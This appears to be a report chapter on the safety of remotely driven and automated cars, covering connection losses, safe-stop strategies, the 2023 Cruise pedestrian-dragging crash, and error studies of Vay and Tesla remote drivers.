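To judge how dangerous a link is, a safety engineer needs to know how often losses occur and how long they last, as well as the percentage of time the link is up. A link that is up 99.9% of the time might drop out 36 times an hour for a tenth of a second each time, which the driver would see as a stutter in the video, or it might fail for three minutes once every 50 hours.

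The 5G Automotive Association's limit for commands is much stricter but has the same weakness. The desk sends a command every 20 ms, or 180,000 an hour, so a target of 99.999% allows 1.8 late commands an hour. If they are late one at a time, the next command arrives 20 ms later and the driver notices nothing. But the target would also allow 100 commands in a row to go missing, a two-second loss, once every 56 hours.

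The strictest hardware target in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, is less than one failure per 100 million hours. The hypothetical link fails 180 million times as often as that limit allows.

The two figures measure different things, so their ratio does not mean that a remotely driven car is 180 million times as dangerous. The ISO target covers only random hardware faults that defeat the car's protections and lead to a hazard, whereas the 1.8 losses an hour include every interruption, even one that happens while the car is stopped at a red light. Random hardware faults also occur at a steady rate, but a mobile link fails because of hills, tunnels and crowds, so its failure rate can change from one street to the next or between noon and rush hour.

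Suppose every loss of connection would be dangerous unless the car brought itself to a safe stop. Keeping dangerous events to 0.00000001 an hour would then require the stopping function to fail no more than once in 180 million losses. If the connection were lost a tenth as often, the limit would be once in 18 million, which is still extremely demanding. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a reliable enough connection, so they propose basing the limits of remote operation on where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself.

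### Using more than one carrier

One way to reduce these losses is to connect the car to two mobile carriers and send everything over both. If each link has 1.8 two-second losses an hour and the losses are independent, both links would be down together about once in 280 hours, which is 500 times less often than a single link, and usually for only about a second.

As with two computers in the same car, the weak point is independence. Carriers may share masts, power supplies or cables, and a tunnel or a jammer blocks them all. If one loss in ten has a cause that affects both carriers, the car loses both about once every five and a half hours:

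0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 shared losses an hour.

The improvement is then only tenfold, and a third carrier would hardly help. The one-in-ten figure is invented. To find the real share, someone would have to drive the service area while recording several carriers' connections at once, because separate coverage figures for each carrier don't show when their gaps coincide.

Brettin and colleagues also discuss responsibility, pointing out that a manufacturer can choose and test a second steering motor but does not control the mobile network's masts or how many other people are using them. Adding a second carrier reduces the number of lost connections, but the manufacturer still cannot guarantee how many will occur.

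### Choosing better roads

Choosing routes with good coverage looks more promising, and measurements support it. In 2017 Neumeier and colleagues drove about 5,200 km on German roads while recording Vodafone's network performance. The median round trip was about 55 ms, and about 96% of readings were below 250 ms, the longest delay they considered acceptable for the network alone. If the other 4% were spread evenly over time, the link would be too slow for 2.4 minutes in every hour, far longer than the 3.6 seconds in the example above.

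Upload speed was a bigger problem. The study assumed that three cameras need 3 megabits a second. A smartphone in the car achieved this in 87% of readings, and a vehicle-mounted unit with two antennas achieved it in 98%, though on different roads. On identical routes, the median upload speed was 20 megabits a second for the vehicle-mounted unit and 13 for the phone, probably because of the unit's antennas. Moving from one mast to the next caused little trouble if the radio technology stayed the same. When the phone also switched to a different technology, upload speed fell by about 9 megabits a second.

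They then chose a 5 km ring around the old town of Ingolstadt where coverage was good, and drove it four times in afternoon traffic. The median round-trip delay was 31 ms, the longest was 71 ms, and upload speed never fell below the required 3 megabits a second.

This shows that route selection can remove bad stretches, but an hour of driving is too short to reveal rare losses. After one hour without a loss, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is three losses an hour, so the test does not rule out the example's rate of 1.8 an hour. Both the networks and the demands on them have changed since 2017. The 5G Automotive Association now assumes 32 megabits a second for four cameras, more than either device's median upload speed in those tests.

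Coverage maps go out of date, even if a company collects more data. A mast may be down for repairs, or a football match may overload a normally quiet cell. Brettin and colleagues describe a procedure by Hans and others that first predicts the connection's failure rate in a new area, then tests it and keeps monitoring it once service begins. If conditions change, the vehicle goes into a minimal risk state until somebody has re-evaluated the area. Germany's remote-driving ordinance also includes network coverage in the description of where a vehicle may operate.

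### Driving more slowly

A small reduction in speed can compensate for a known delay. A driver inside a car at 50 km/h who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres. A remote driver with the same reaction time can stop in that distance from 42 km/h if the link adds 0.5 seconds of delay, or from 45 km/h if it adds 0.3 seconds.

Neumeier proposes a system that automatically suggests such speed reductions based on the current delay, the road's curves and the vehicle ahead. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the safe gap in seconds is the driver's reaction time plus the delay. A half-second delay therefore adds half a second to the gap a remote driver needs.

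This works only while the system can measure the delay and the driver can still brake. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) points out that speed adjustment, better routes and faster hardware reduce the effects of a poor connection but cannot prevent a complete loss. At 10 mph, a car that loses its link for two seconds travels nearly 9 metres, about two car lengths, unless something on board stops it sooner.

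## Stopping safely when driving cannot continue

When a remotely driven car loses its link, or an ADS meets something it cannot handle, the car usually stops. A stationary car cannot run into anyone, and even slowing down helps because crash energy grows with the square of speed. Stopping is also easy to automate, since braking in a straight line requires no map, route or interpretation of the scene.

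A stationary car is still an obstacle. When NHTSA (2022) began investigating hard braking and stuck vehicles at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, it noted that other vehicles could hit the cars, stranded passengers could be at risk when getting out, and the cars could block other traffic, including emergency vehicles.

### Where a car can stop

Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, need not carry the least possible risk. The remaining risk depends largely on where the vehicle stops. Kröger and Brettin compare stops in a traffic lane with stops on the shoulder, on motorways and on slower roads. Stopping in a motorway lane is the most dangerous, because the difference in speed between the stopped car and the traffic behind it is so large. The difference is smaller on urban and rural roads, where drivers are also more used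 to stopped vehicles. Stopping on the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. This ranking is based on reasoning, not crash data.

A minimal risk manoeuvre therefore involves a choice. Brettin and colleagues argue that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing one, even if it ends up somewhere safe.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street, with a van close behind and a junction ahead, when it has to end its trip. An ADS with working sensors can detect the van, brake lightly, clear the junction and pull in at the next free stretch of kerb. It can also change its plan if a cyclist is already in that space.

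A remotely driven car with no ADS has none of these options once its link fails. It can hold the steering wheel straight or at its last angle, but either way it will soon leave its lane unless it stops. Many current designs therefore brake to a standstill at once. BSI Flex 1886, a British guide to remote operation, describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre" in many situations.

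The driver-assistance features in ordinary cars are not enough to stop a remotely driven vehicle safely when it loses its connection. Automatic emergency braking reacts to an imminent collision but cannot choose a place to stop. Lane-keeping combined with cruise control can follow a road, but its designers assume that a driver is supervising it, and the remote driver can no longer do that.

### The driver behind

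In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin and colleagues simulated what happens behind a car that brakes when its link fails. They used drone recordings of real traffic on a straight urban road in Germany with a 50 km/h limit. From these they selected pairs of vehicles in which a car or van had been following another vehicle in the same lane for at least a second, with no pedestrians or cyclists close by. Each video frame of each pair became a start scene with the recorded speeds and gap, which gave about 186,000 scenes.

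In every scene the vehicle in front loses its connection at time zero and brakes until it stops. It brakes either firmly, losing 3.41 metres per second of speed every second, or gently, at half that rate. The firm rate is a compromise between everyday braking and an emergency stop. The driver behind does nothing for a fixed reaction time and then responds according to one of two models:

- In the sudden braking model, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 metres per second squared until the car stops.
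- In the intelligent driver model, which traffic researchers use to simulate flowing traffic, the driver adjusts the braking continuously to restore a comfortable gap. The braking is often softer and lasts longer, but can reach the same maximum.

The table shows the share of start scenes that ended in a rear-end collision.

| Reaction time | Firm braking, sudden braking model | Firm braking, intelligent driver model | Gentle braking, sudden braking model | Gentle braking, intelligent driver model |
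|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 47% | 6% | 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 73% | 19% | 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 86% | 37% | 83% |

The result depends heavily on which row is used. Brettin and colleagues cite an American study that used 2 seconds to cover the "overwhelming majority" of drivers, and American road designers assume 2.5 seconds. These values are cautious because they were chosen to include slow drivers, and an alert driver watching the brake lights may need only about a second. However, a driver can often anticipate ordinary braking from a red light or a child at the kerb, whereas nothing outside the car signals a lost connection.

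Brettin and colleagues warn that these percentages are shares of scenes, not crash frequencies. Successive frames of the same two vehicles are nearly identical, so one tailgater can contribute dozens of scenes. All 63 collisions at a reaction time of zero came from one pair of vehicles. The simulation also leaves out how often a connection fails and how often another vehicle is following closely when it does. Many newer cars would brake automatically for the stopping vehicle, which would prevent some of the collisions or make them less severe.

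The two models also deserve different weight, because the intelligent driver model was not made for studying rear-end collisions. Brettin and colleagues added the sudden braking model for that reason. The lower figures in the table are safer to rely on, and they are still high enough to matter.

A rough calculation shows why. Take the previous section's invented rate of 1.8 two-second losses an hour, and suppose that somebody is following the car for a tenth of its driving time. If the car braked firmly at every loss and 27% of the followers hit it, there would be

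1.8 × 0.1 × 0.27 ≈ 0.05 collisions an hour,

or one every 20 hours. No service could operate like that, so a car cannot respond to every short interruption with a firm stop. But waiting is dangerous too, because nobody is driving the car in the meantime. One earlier proposal that Brettin and colleagues review would let the response depend on how long the connection has been gone, with the car stopping, pulling over or driving itself to a safer place. The last two responses already require some of the abilities of an ADS.

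### Why the braking rate cancels out

A simple rule explains most of the pattern in the first column of results. Suppose both vehicles travel at speed v and brake at the same rate a, and the driver behind starts braking t seconds late. The front vehicle stops after a distance of v²/2a. The one behind first covers v × t at full speed and then needs the same v²/2a to stop. To avoid a collision, it must therefore have started with a gap of at least

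v × t.

At 50 km/h, which is 13.9 metres per second, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs a gap of about 21 metres.

The braking rate cancels out, so it doesn't affect whether the vehicles collide as long as both brake equally hard. Brettin and colleagues also ran the intelligent driver model with both vehicles braking at up to 6.5 metres per second squared, nearly twice the firm rate, and a reaction time of one second. The collision rate was 10%, compared with 9% before.

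Under this rule, two vehicles travelling at the same speed collide if the driver behind is following by less than their own reaction time. The 27% in the table is therefore roughly the share of scenes in which someone was driving less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front. Drivers who follow this closely usually avoid a collision because they can see why the traffic ahead might slow.

The braking rate does affect how severe the collision is. The front vehicle loses a × t of speed while the driver behind is reacting, and under these assumptions the speed difference at impact cannot exceed this amount. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the limit is 18 km/h for firm braking and 35 km/h for braking at 6.5 metres per second squared.

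Even the lower of these matters, because an industry guide that Brettin and colleagues use assigns at least the lowest injury class to rear impacts above a threshold somewhere between 4 and 10 km/h. They conclude that a fixed rule of braking to a standstill can itself be a functional insufficiency, because it fails in an everyday situation.

The danger is greater if the vehicle behind is a heavy truck, because the occupants of the lighter vehicle in a collision suffer worse injuries. Even if the remotely driven car is empty, the truck driver could be hurt, the impact could push the car onto the pavement, or the truck could stop in time but be hit by the next vehicle.

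### Braking gently and keeping the road clear

In the simulation, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, halving the braking rate reduced collisions from 27% to 6% in one model and from 47% to 7% in the other. The driver behind can then brake twice as hard as the vehicle in front, so soon after reacting they are moving more slowly than it and the gap stops shrinking. At 50 km/h, the gap they need falls from 21 metres to about 4.

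Gentle braking increases the danger ahead of the car. Firm braking from 50 km/h takes 28 metres and about four seconds, and gentle braking takes twice the distance and time. A car without an ADS has nobody steering it for those 56 metres, so it may leave its lane or roll into a vehicle that has stopped ahead. The simulation counted only rear-end collisions on a straight line, so it cannot show which braking rate would cause the least harm overall.

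Researchers at the Technical University of Munich proposed showing the remote driver a "free corridor", the path along which the car would brake if the link failed at that moment. The remote driver must keep this path free of obstacles throughout the drive. If the link fails, the car follows the path and stops within it. The car must be able to steer itself along a path it already has, but it does not need to interpret the scene.

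The length of the corridor limits the car's speed. With 20 metres of clear road, a car can travel at up to 42 km/h if it brakes firmly, or 30 km/h if it brakes gently. These figures don't include any time to detect the loss. Braking gently from 50 km/h would require 56 metres of clear road, and in city traffic other drivers would probably pull into the space. Brettin and colleagues point out that it might be impossible to keep the corridor clear on winding roads, in roadworks or beside parked cars. With a shorter corridor, the car has to brake hard again, which brings back the problem of the driver behind.

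A corridor that is empty when the link fails can have a pedestrian in it two seconds later, particularly if a parked van was hiding them. A driver inside the car or an ADS can still respond when the pedestrian appears, but a car that is only following a stored path cannot. Automatic emergency braking could add protection, though it does not guarantee that the car will avoid a collision.

### Limiting remote operation to where the car can stop itself

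The remaining option is to give the car its own system for perceiving the road and carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving or remote assistance only in conditions in which this system can bring the car to an adequate stop.

Suppose an ADS hands over to a remote driver at roadworks outside its ODD, and the link fails halfway through. The remote driver was needed only because the ADS was not designed for these roadworks, so nothing on board is designed to stop the car safely there. The car might still stop without harm, but only by luck. If the roadworks were inside the ODD, the ADS would work as a backup, but there would be little reason to call a remote driver.

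They resolve this by defining a second, usually larger, ODD for remote operation, based on what the stopping system can do. In their example, a car travels on a motorway section with a limit of 80 km/h. The ADS can drive it in dry weather but not in rain. The stopping system works in both, so a remote driver may take over when it starts to rain. Neither system can handle snow, so the authorities might permit the service in summer but not in winter.

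With a stopping system in the vehicle, the safety of a remotely driven car depends on that system instead of the mobile network. A lost connection ends the trip but should not endanger anyone. The safety case (the structured argument that the car is safe enough) therefore rests on a component that the manufacturer can design, duplicate and test. Brettin and colleagues suggest that the connection would then need only ordinary quality management, not one of the formal safety ratings in ISO 26262.

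That last step goes too far if the stopping system can fail. The system has to work every time the connection is lost, so halving the number of lost connections would halve the number of failed stops. A better network and routes with good coverage would therefore still make the car safer.

The proposal also removes much of the appeal of remote driving. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that a system able to stop the car safely with no human to fall back on is a Level 4 system. A company that chose remote driving to avoid developing an ADS would have to develop a good part of one anyway. That system would also have to work in the difficult places, such as roadworks, that led the company to use a remote driver.

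The stopping system's task is more limited than a full ADS's, however. It has to drive for seconds, not hours, and never has to complete a journey. It only has to come to rest without hitting anyone or being hit, not work out how to get past the cones. The early version of Waymo's backup computer shows that such a limited system is possible, though Waymo built it for a car that already had a full ADS. How much easier the limited task is remains unknown, because Brettin and colleagues propose a concept and report no prototype or road test. One of the four authors works for Vay, which would have to meet such a requirement.

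By contrast, ISO 23793-1, an international standard for these manoeuvres, treats them as a function of the ADS, not of a separate system. Germany's remote-driving ordinance requires a function that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre but does not specify what it must be able to do.

### How Cruise's cars stopped

A car with an ADS may still stop unsafely. NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise partly because of three reports in which the ADS had braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind. In each case, the braking made the car harder to avoid, and the road user hit the back of it. Four of the hard-braking crashes that NHTSA examined caused injuries. The Independent reported that Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis in August 2024 to correct the braking with new software.

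The most serious case had happened ten months earlier, at 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. An empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were travelling side by side through a junction in San Francisco while a woman crossed the street ahead of them against the signal. She had passed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Koopman uses two reports that Cruise commissioned, from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, to reconstruct what happened next.

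| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| 0.8 s before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it |
| 0.25 s before | The Cruise car's computer sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s after | The car stops with her underneath |
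| 1.83 s after | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants in Arizona connect while the car is moving |
| 5.8 s after | The car detects that a wheel is slipping and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s after | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

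The pullover in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet was a minimal risk manoeuvre. Clearing the lane might have been sensible after a minor bump from the side. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent identified three errors that led the car to move on: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. One of its cameras had her legs in view throughout. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the errors were a functional insufficiency.

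The car waited a twentieth of a second before it moved, and the remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact. According to Cruise's notes, one of them saw a person thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian could have prevented the dragging. The case for remote assistance is unusually strong here because the car was already stationary and a delay of a few seconds would have done almost no harm. But remote confirmation depends on the assistants interpreting the scene correctly, and Cruise's staff first recorded the event as a minor collision.

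The initial impact was a separate failure. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The car had accelerated while she was crossing in front of it because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It also did not slow down in response to the collision in the next lane.

Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded Cruise cars blocked traffic may have influenced the decision to let the cars pull over by themselves. If so, an attempt to keep stranded cars from blocking traffic contributed to a worse outcome. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. It told NHTSA that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

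On the day after the crash, Cruise staff met regulators and did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it. They played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but in several meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Koopman recommends reading both commissioned reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. The chief executive resigned, Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, and by January 2025 it had stopped operating.

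### Moving a stopped car

Sometimes a car should move again after it has stopped. Kröger and Brettin examine the remote operator's choices once a car has reached a minimal risk condition: leave it there, return it to traffic, or move it only as far as a better place. If the car is in a motorway lane, they see a strong reason to try to reach the shoulder. But the remote connection may fail on the way and leave the car somewhere worse, a damaged car may swerve into the next lane, and drivers who expect it to stay still may not be ready for it to move.

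Two brainstorming sessions covered five of the nearly 30 identified reasons for stopping and produced a tree of yes-or-no questions for each. In most cases, the car could reach a minimal risk condition safely. In some, it would have kept driving when it should not have, which raises the question of whether someone should monitor it constantly. The trees don't include probabilities, so they show what can happen but not how often.

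Kröger and Brettin conclude that the operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. Their remedy resembles the proposal for remote operation. They suggest that the car should perhaps not drive on a road where stopping would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if its ADS can handle the road.

### Stops that block other people

Most bad stops do not directly injure anyone. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 reports of automated vehicles behaving badly around stops, drawn from news stories, public hearings and city documents. In Austin, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting in 2026 and blocked an ambulance crew until somebody steered it out of the way. During a storm in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped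 together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. San Francisco's transport agency also reported repeated unplanned stops in front of buses and trams.

In cases like these, the cars reduced their own risk of a collision but left other people to deal with the consequences. A human driver who broke down in front of an ambulance could push the car aside or follow a paramedic's instructions. A driverless car has to recognise the paramedic's authority and interpret their gestures, or connect them to remote staff, which takes time that an emergency crew may not have.

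Tandon and colleagues conclude that vehicles need to understand instructions from people at the scene, and that remote guidance can also help. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions. Smoke, darkness and several people waving at once would make recognition harder. Better gesture recognition would have done little for the cars that blocked a ramp during the storm, which needed to choose a better place to stop.

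The collection is weaker evidence about stopping than its title suggests. One of the 11 reports concerns a food-delivery robot. Four describe vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still or kept away, including one that drove away from police officers during a traffic stop and one that drove through emergency scenes into fallen power lines. A third is the Cruise crash. Tandon and colleagues attribute the additional harm in that crash to the sudden stop, but Koopman's timeline shows that the car caused it by moving again.

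Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies record such incidents inconsistently. They do not report how many stops went well, so readers cannot calculate from their list how often an ADS chooses a bad place to stop. Crash statistics do not provide this rate either, because a stopped car can delay an ambulance without touching it.

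## Errors of people who drive remotely

A remote driver can sometimes move a car that has stopped in a bad place. But remote drivers rely on delayed video and cannot feel the car move, which leads to mistakes they might not make from the driver's seat.

### What a remote driver cannot sense

A remote driver has to judge braking from the picture, after a delay, whereas a driver in an ordinary car feels it slow down at once and adjusts the pedal. The picture is also flat, so a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further off. A camera that sits higher or lower than a driver's eyes changes how fast the road seems to pass.

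*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes how Vay's desk in Las Vegas is designed to make up for these losses. The table lists the desk's equipment alongside the mistakes each loss is likely to cause.

| What the driver lacks | Likely mistake | What Vay provides |
|---|---|---|
| The feel of braking and cornering | Braking too late or too hard, or taking a turn too fast | Resistance in the steering wheel, and g-force readings on screen |
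| A full field of view | Missing something low down or close beside the car | Three screens showing several cameras |
| Depth | Misjudging the distance to a stop line or the width of a gap | Lines showing the car's planned path, with a margin of a metre on each side |
| Natural sound | Noticing a siren, a horn or a scraping tyre too late | Microphones outside the car, and headphones |
| Personal danger | Taking a risk that the driver would refuse inside the car | No direct substitute |

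The effect of personal danger is the hardest to establish. Remote drivers are not physically hurt when their car crashes, which could encourage risk-taking. But Vay records the car's speed and acceleration every second and knows who was driving, so its staff may be more careful than unmonitored private motorists.

### 183 interventions in Las Vegas

The most detailed evidence of remote drivers' mistakes on public roads comes from trainees at Vay. Hans, who works in Vay's safety department, and Adamy, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, studied 25 trainees who drove a total of 14,292 km between August 2023 and December 2024. A safety driver sat in the car and could override the trainee with the steering wheel or pedals. Trainees announced what they were about to do, so the safety driver could step in if the car did something else.

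Safety drivers intervened 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, or once every 78 km and about once every three and a half hours of driving. Hans and Adamy classified the mistakes from video. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from their percentages, show how often safety drivers had to intervene at two levels of remote-driving experience.

| Trainee's mistake | Interventions | Under 200 km of experience | 200 to 800 km of experience |
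|---|---|---|---|
| Did not respond properly to other road users or obstacles | 69 | Once per 84 km | Once per 508 km |
| Began to leave the lane | 41 | Once per 122 km | Once per 1,451 km |
| Braked too late for a sign or traffic light | 35 | Once per 153 km | Once per 1,270 km |
| Mishandled a light that was changing to red | 14 | – | – |
| Other | 24 | – | – |

Remote drivers cannot feel the vehicle move, which would explain late braking well. In 25 of the 27 cases involving the least experienced trainees, the trainee noticed the sign or light and called it out but did not brake enough. Lane departures happened mostly below 12 mph, often in turns, and about four in five were to the left. Hans and Adamy suggest delay, lack of feel or distorted spatial perception as possible reasons. All three were present on every drive, so the study cannot separate their effects.

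The largest category is harder to interpret because Hans and Adamy call it being "impatient" with other road users but define it as a failure to react in time. An impatient driver pulls out too early to avoid waiting, while a driver who reacts late may not have noticed the other car. Better video might help the driver who reacts late but not the impatient one.

Interventions fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km and levelled off between 400 and 500 km. Trainees with 200 to 800 km of experience still needed at least 35 interventions in 10,159 km, or one every 290 km. The fall may not be entirely due to learning, because all 25 trainees contributed to the first 200 km but only 16 drove beyond 500 km. The curve exaggerates the learning if the weakest trainees dropped out, but understates it if the best ones qualified early and left the data.

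Most of the mistakes were minor. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) grade the same 183 interventions by what could have happened without the safety driver. The largest class, with 104 cases, covers minor violations, such as missing a stop sign, and situations in which others would have had to react, but not in an emergency. They saw a significant chance of damage to the car in only two cases and did not expect serious injuries in either. Because the safety driver intervened, these grades are judgements, and Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they cannot know which mistakes would have become dangerous.

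The rate of one intervention per 78 km comes from trainees and should not be applied to Vay's commercial service, where qualified drivers, who should make fewer mistakes, operate cars with nobody else inside. But the study covered only daylight driving, without rain, snow or ice, on streets with limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h). It also left out interventions due to technical failures or other people's driving, so the total number was probably higher. A safety driver would sometimes step in with an ordinary driver too, and nobody drove the same streets from inside the car for comparison, so it is unclear from the study how many of the 183 mistakes came from driving remotely.

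### Braking by eye

Hans and Adamy also looked for harsh manoeuvres in 2,644 km of driving by 20 remote drivers, including trips with nobody in the car. They found 558 cases of harsh braking, or one every 4.7 km. They counted braking as harsh if the car slowed by more than 2.5 metres per second each second. That threshold is gentler than the firm braking in the simulation of lost connections, so many of these cases would have been uncomfortable rather than dangerous.

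Some of the drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light and then had to brake hard, usually from more than 12 mph. Others braked harder than they needed to, mostly before junctions. One would expect both errors from people who cannot feel how quickly the car is slowing.

The drivers gave a similar account. Of 19 who answered a questionnaire, 11 named braking as a challenge. One with 200 to 500 km of experience wrote that "figuring out the braking pressure when coming to a stop can be difficult". More experienced drivers had developed techniques for this. One released the accelerator a few metres before it seemed necessary, and another lined up an on-screen marker with the stop line. A driver with more than 3,000 km of experience called the timing of the brakes "second nature".

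Harsh acceleration was even more common, at 979 cases, but remote driving may not be the main reason. The cars were electric Kias, and one driver said it is easy to forget how quickly electric cars accelerate. Experienced drivers accelerated hard more often than beginners. Hans and Adamy attribute this to better control, but it could also be overconfidence, and the data are not enough to tell which.

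### Taking over in the middle of a trip

A remote driver who takes over partway through a trip does not know how the car came to be where it is. They have to work out why the ADS stopped, what is just outside the cameras' view and which way the front wheels are pointing. If this takes five seconds, a car at 35 mph travels 78 metres. Tesla's 2 mph limit for taking direct control avoids that danger. A stationary car gives the remote driver time to look around, but Tesla's crash reports show that people still make mistakes after such handovers.

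Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes, using narratives that Tesla filed with NHTSA. Two of them happened in Austin. In July 2025, an ADS did not move the car forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. The remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The report lists a minor injury. In January 2026, a remote operator took over a stationary car and drove it into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that neither car was carrying passengers.

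The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. It went onto a grassy slope and, at 2 mph, hit what Tesla called "a hidden tree stump". The crash damaged property but injured nobody.

In late November, Motorhead counted five such crashes, including two beyond those already described. Three of the five have happened since Tesla began running cars without safety monitors on 22 January. In four of the five, according to Motorhead, the ADS had stopped or could not proceed before the remote operator took control. The narrative of the other crash does not include a reason for the takeover.

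This small count depends on a close reading of the narratives. Tesla did not list a remote operator as the driver type in its reports on the two Austin crashes. It first did so in the Houston report, but its narrative there is less clear about who was steering. Tesla wrote that the ADS "was being supported remotely" and called the person a "remote assistance operator". If the operator was only suggesting a route, the crash belongs in a different category, remote assistance. The driver type Tesla listed makes remote driving more likely, and both Electrek and Motorhead interpret the crash that way.

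Tesla also recorded the ADS as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. The reporting rules may explain this. NHTSA's original 2021 order required a report if an ADS had been in use within 30 seconds of a crash, so a company could report an ADS crash even if a person had just taken over. Anyone who counts crashes by that field alone will attribute remote drivers' mistakes to the software. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that the data may be incomplete or unverified.

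Commentators have drawn stronger conclusions than these reports allow. Tesla has not disclosed the total number of remote takeovers, so the crash rate is unknown. Five crashes in 500 takeovers would be a rate of 1%, which would be alarming even at walking pace, while five in 50,000 would be 0.01%. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports include only the interventions that did. Motorhead holds Tesla at fault in all five crashes, which is hard to dispute when a car hits a fence or a barricade. However, the published details do not establish whether the operator misjudged the distance, saw the obstacle too late because of delay, or never had it in view.

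In the two Austin crashes, the safety monitor aboard did not prevent the collision. A Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so people inside have even less chance to step in.

### Tired drivers and several cars

Remote driving can tire people in two ways. Continuous driving demands constant attention to a screen, and one of Vay's most experienced drivers said that remote drivers "always have to stay highly concentrated". A person who waits for an ADS to request a driver has little to do for long periods, then suddenly has to pay full attention. People are generally poor at staying alert when almost nothing happens.

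The Vay studies did not measure workload. The 25 trainees drove for an average of 26 hours each, which is too little to show the effect of months of full shifts. A control centre can replace a tired driver without sending anyone to the vehicle, which is an advantage over a lone truck driver. The replacement has to understand the scene from scratch, so the safest time to change drivers is when the car is parked.

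A remote driver can steer only one car at a time. A company can still have fewer remote drivers than cars if an ADS does most of the driving, but a car may then have to wait for help. Suppose each car needs a remote driver for three minutes every two hours, and requests arrive at random. A person responsible for ten cars is busy a quarter of the time, so about one request in four has to wait. If four people share forty cars, only about one request in fifty has to wait because all four are busy.

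Sharing the cars therefore shortens the wait but makes the handover harder. A person responsible for ten cars might remember that one of them had just turned into a dead end, but with forty cars in the pool, the next available person has probably never seen that car before. Since the car is stationary, the company can reduce the risk by requiring the driver to check every camera before moving off. This takes a few seconds and makes the most sense if the car has stopped somewhere safe.

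### How much a speed cap helps

With a one-second reaction, a half-second delay and hard braking, a remote driver needs about 41 metres to stop from 35 mph, 8 metres from 10 mph and 1.4 metres from 2 mph. A car also collides with about 20 times as much energy at 9 mph as at 2 mph.

The three Tesla crashes described above all happened below the company's 10 mph limit for remote driving. The limit probably reduced the damage, but even at 2 mph a remote driver can hit something the cameras do not show. Waymo's unused tool for clearing a lane also restricts the steering to fixed angles, which gives the person using it fewer ways to make a mistake.

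In the Vay data, about 61% of the failures to respond to other road users happened below 6 mph, and Hans and Adamy call low speeds the most error-prone. But they don't report how far the trainees drove at each speed, so the data can't show whether slow driving is more dangerous. Cars move slowly at junctions, where they meet the most other road users, so many mistakes would happen at low speed even if speed made no difference. At lights that were changing to red, nine of the 14 interventions happened above 19 mph, where a driver has less time to decide.

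### Better displays and more training

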